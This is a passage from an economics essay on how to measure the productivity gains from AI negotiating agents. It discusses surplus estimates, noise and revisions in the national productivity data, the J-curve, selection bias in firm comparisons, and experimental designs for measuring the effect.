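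A more realistic calculation needs several other numbers. Suppose firms bargain over purchases worth 10% of GDP, the potential surplus is 20% of the purchases' value, failed bargaining loses 20% of that surplus, and agents could recover a quarter of the loss. The gain is then 10% × 20% × 20% × 25%, or 0.1% of GDP. Applying the 20% loss rate directly to GDP would give a figure 200 times as large.

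Even the 0.1% could be too high, because a dealer who fails to sell a car on Tuesday may sell it to someone else a week later. Larsen's estimate allows for what the seller can expect from that later sale, but not for what the second buyer gains. If agents make the first deal succeed, the second buyer may have to do without the car, and adding up the gains from such deals would leave out that buyer's loss.

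The same problem arises in production. If agents help 1,000 workshops win orders they would otherwise have missed, the workshops need more welders and steel. One workshop can hire a welder with little effect on other firms, but 1,000 workshops would take welders from other firms or push up welders' wages. The gain to the economy is what the welders produce in their new jobs minus what they produced in their old ones.

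In the dispute between Martellini and Menzio on one side and Córdoba and colleagues on the other, the gain from easier job search depended on how common very good matches are. Estimating the gain from bargaining agents would require similar assumptions about trades that have not yet taken place.

### Looking for the effect in national figures

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). Nobody can tell from this figure whether agents raised growth by 0.06 percentage points, had no effect or lowered it, because there is no way to observe the same economy without them.

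Without a control group, researchers usually compare productivity growth with that of an earlier period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (August 2026) puts average labor productivity growth since late 2019 at 2.1% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But most of the years since 2019 came before anyone could buy a negotiating agent, and the average since 1947 is also 2.1%.

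Yearly productivity growth also varies far too much for such a small effect to be detected soon. Output per hour fell by 1.5% in 2022 and rose by 3.0% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (March 2026 release). If yearly growth normally has a standard deviation of about 1 point, and economists know exactly what average growth would be without agents, then the average of n years of data has a standard error of 1/√n points. It would take about 1,100 years of data for an effect of 0.06 points to be twice the standard error, and about 11 years for an effect ten times as large.

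Revisions to the data also make the effect harder to estimate. In March, the Bureau estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025. By August, it had lowered that estimate to 1.6%. Quartz (2026) reports that in June the Bureau cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%. In August, the Bureau raised it back to 0.8%.

Annual rates make these quarterly revisions look larger than they are. A quarter's growth at an annual rate of 1.2% adds only about 0.3% to the level of output per hour. But in March the Bureau also raised its estimate for the whole of 2024 by 0.2 points, mainly because new payroll data showed that people had worked fewer hours than it had estimated. That revision is more than three times the supposed effect of bargaining agents.

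The estimate for the latest quarter may change too. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the Bureau's first estimate of productivity growth at an annual rate. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had released the first of its three estimates of GDP growth for the quarter (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). If a later estimate raises output and estimated hours worked stay the same, most of the extra output will appear as higher productivity.

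Other uses of AI are spreading at the same time. Wiseman reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4%, as companies built up their capacity for AI. More equipment raises output per hour even if total factor productivity doesn't change. Measuring total factor productivity instead removes this effect, but would still combine the effects of bargaining agents with those of AI programmers, AI customer service and everything else that makes firms more efficient.

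### When adopting agents lowers productivity first

The measured effect may also have the wrong sign at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major new technology has to reorganise its work, train its staff and collect data, but statisticians record little of this investment as output.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million worth of goods a year. Five employees spend a year sorting old contracts, writing instructions for agents and testing them. Sales fall to $9.5 million, so output per hour appears to fall by 5%, although the firm has built something useful. The next year the five return to their normal work, and the agents free five other people to make goods. Sales rise to $10.5 million, so output per hour appears to rise by 10.5%, but the lasting gain over the original level is 5%.

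Measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a J on a graph. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, after correcting for unrecorded investment connected with computers and software, American total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

Productivity figures could be flat because agents have no effect or because of a J-curve, so flat figures aren't proof that agents don't work, or evidence that a boom is coming. Data on how much firms spend preparing for agents would help distinguish the two explanations. The J-curve's initial dip could also be small, since eBay's translation system raised exports without buyers or sellers reorganising.

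### Comparing firms that use agents with firms that don't

Data on individual firms provide many more observations than national figures do. But firms choose whether to adopt agents, and well-managed firms may adopt them first. Suppose productivity grows by 4% a year at firms with agents and by 1% at the others. If the adopters' productivity was already growing by 3.5% a year before they adopted agents, the agents added at most 0.5 percentage points, rather than the 3-point difference between the two groups.

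A bargaining agent can also raise a firm's measured productivity by transferring income from another firm. Suppose a manufacturer produces $10 million of value added a year and its agent wins $200,000 in discounts from a supplier of the same size. The manufacturer's value added rises by 2% with the same staff and the supplier's falls by 2%, so their combined output is unchanged. A researcher who looks only at the manufacturer would report a productivity gain of 2%, and one who uses the supplier as a comparison would report 4%.

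Accurate price data for each firm's purchases would reveal the discount, but most company accounts show only total spending. A study of firms therefore has to follow both sides of each deal for long enough to show whether suppliers respond by cutting quality or raising next year's price.

### Experiments that could measure the gain

Randomly assigning agents would remove the bias that arises because better firms adopt them first. But if researchers assign agents to individual buyers within one market, those buyers may gain by taking good deals from buyers without agents. Researchers would then measure a benefit even if the market as a whole gained nothing.

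Researchers can avoid this by assigning agents to whole markets. A company that runs 80 local marketplaces could give agents only to buyers in 20 of them, only to sellers in 20, to both sides in 20, and to nobody in the other 20. If prices fall where only buyers have agents, rise where only sellers do, and are unchanged where both do, while the number of trades stays the same everywhere, then agents are moving money between the two sides. If the markets with agents on both sides instead make more trades and use fewer hours of people's time, premises 1 and 2 hold there.

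In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues used a similar design to study a French programme that helped young people find work. They divided 235 local areas into groups and offered help to a different share of jobseekers in each group, from none to all. People who got help were more likely to find stable jobs, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, and the advantage had faded within about a year. Comparing jobseekers within a single area would have overstated the programme's benefit.

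To measure surplus as well as trades, researchers need people's reservation prices. They could ask a random sample of sellers for the lowest price they would accept, then draw a price at random and, if it is at least as high as the seller's figure, buy the item at that price. A seller can't gain by lying, because the answer affects only whether the sale happens, not the price. The researchers would then have to take these items off the market so that the answers don't reach buyers' agents.

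Large organisations could run a different experiment when they introduce agents for procurement. Suppose a government has 40 purchasing departments and can equip only ten every six months. If it chooses the order by lottery, researchers can estimate what would have happened without agents from the departments still waiting. Mobile phones also reached different parts of Kerala's coast at different times, but a lottery would keep the government from picking the most promising departments first.

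The records should include prices, staff hours at the departments and their suppliers, the number of bidders, late deliveries and defects. Researchers should compare departments that have agents only with departments that don't have them yet, because a comparison with earlier adopters whose benefits are still growing could underestimate the effect. A supplier that sells to several departments could also carry new habits from one to another, so it would be better to group departments that share suppliers and give them agents at the same time.

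Estimates from experiments like these could replace the guesses of 50% and 60% in the calculation based on Hulten's theorem. The experiments would also measure how many trades agents add, but not what the extra workers and materials would otherwise have produced. To estimate that, researchers would have to combine the results with data on wages and markups in other industries, as Baqaee and Farhi's method requires.

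Measuring the time households save would require *time-use surveys*, in which people record what they do during a day. The surveys would have to record time spent searching, haggling and checking an agent's work separately, along with whether the person used an agent. Researchers could then give a random half of the participants free access to an agent. If agents saved 260 million American adults five minutes a week each, they would save about 1.1 billion hours a year. At $25 an hour, that time is worth about $28 billion, or 0.1% of GDP, although GDP would not include it.
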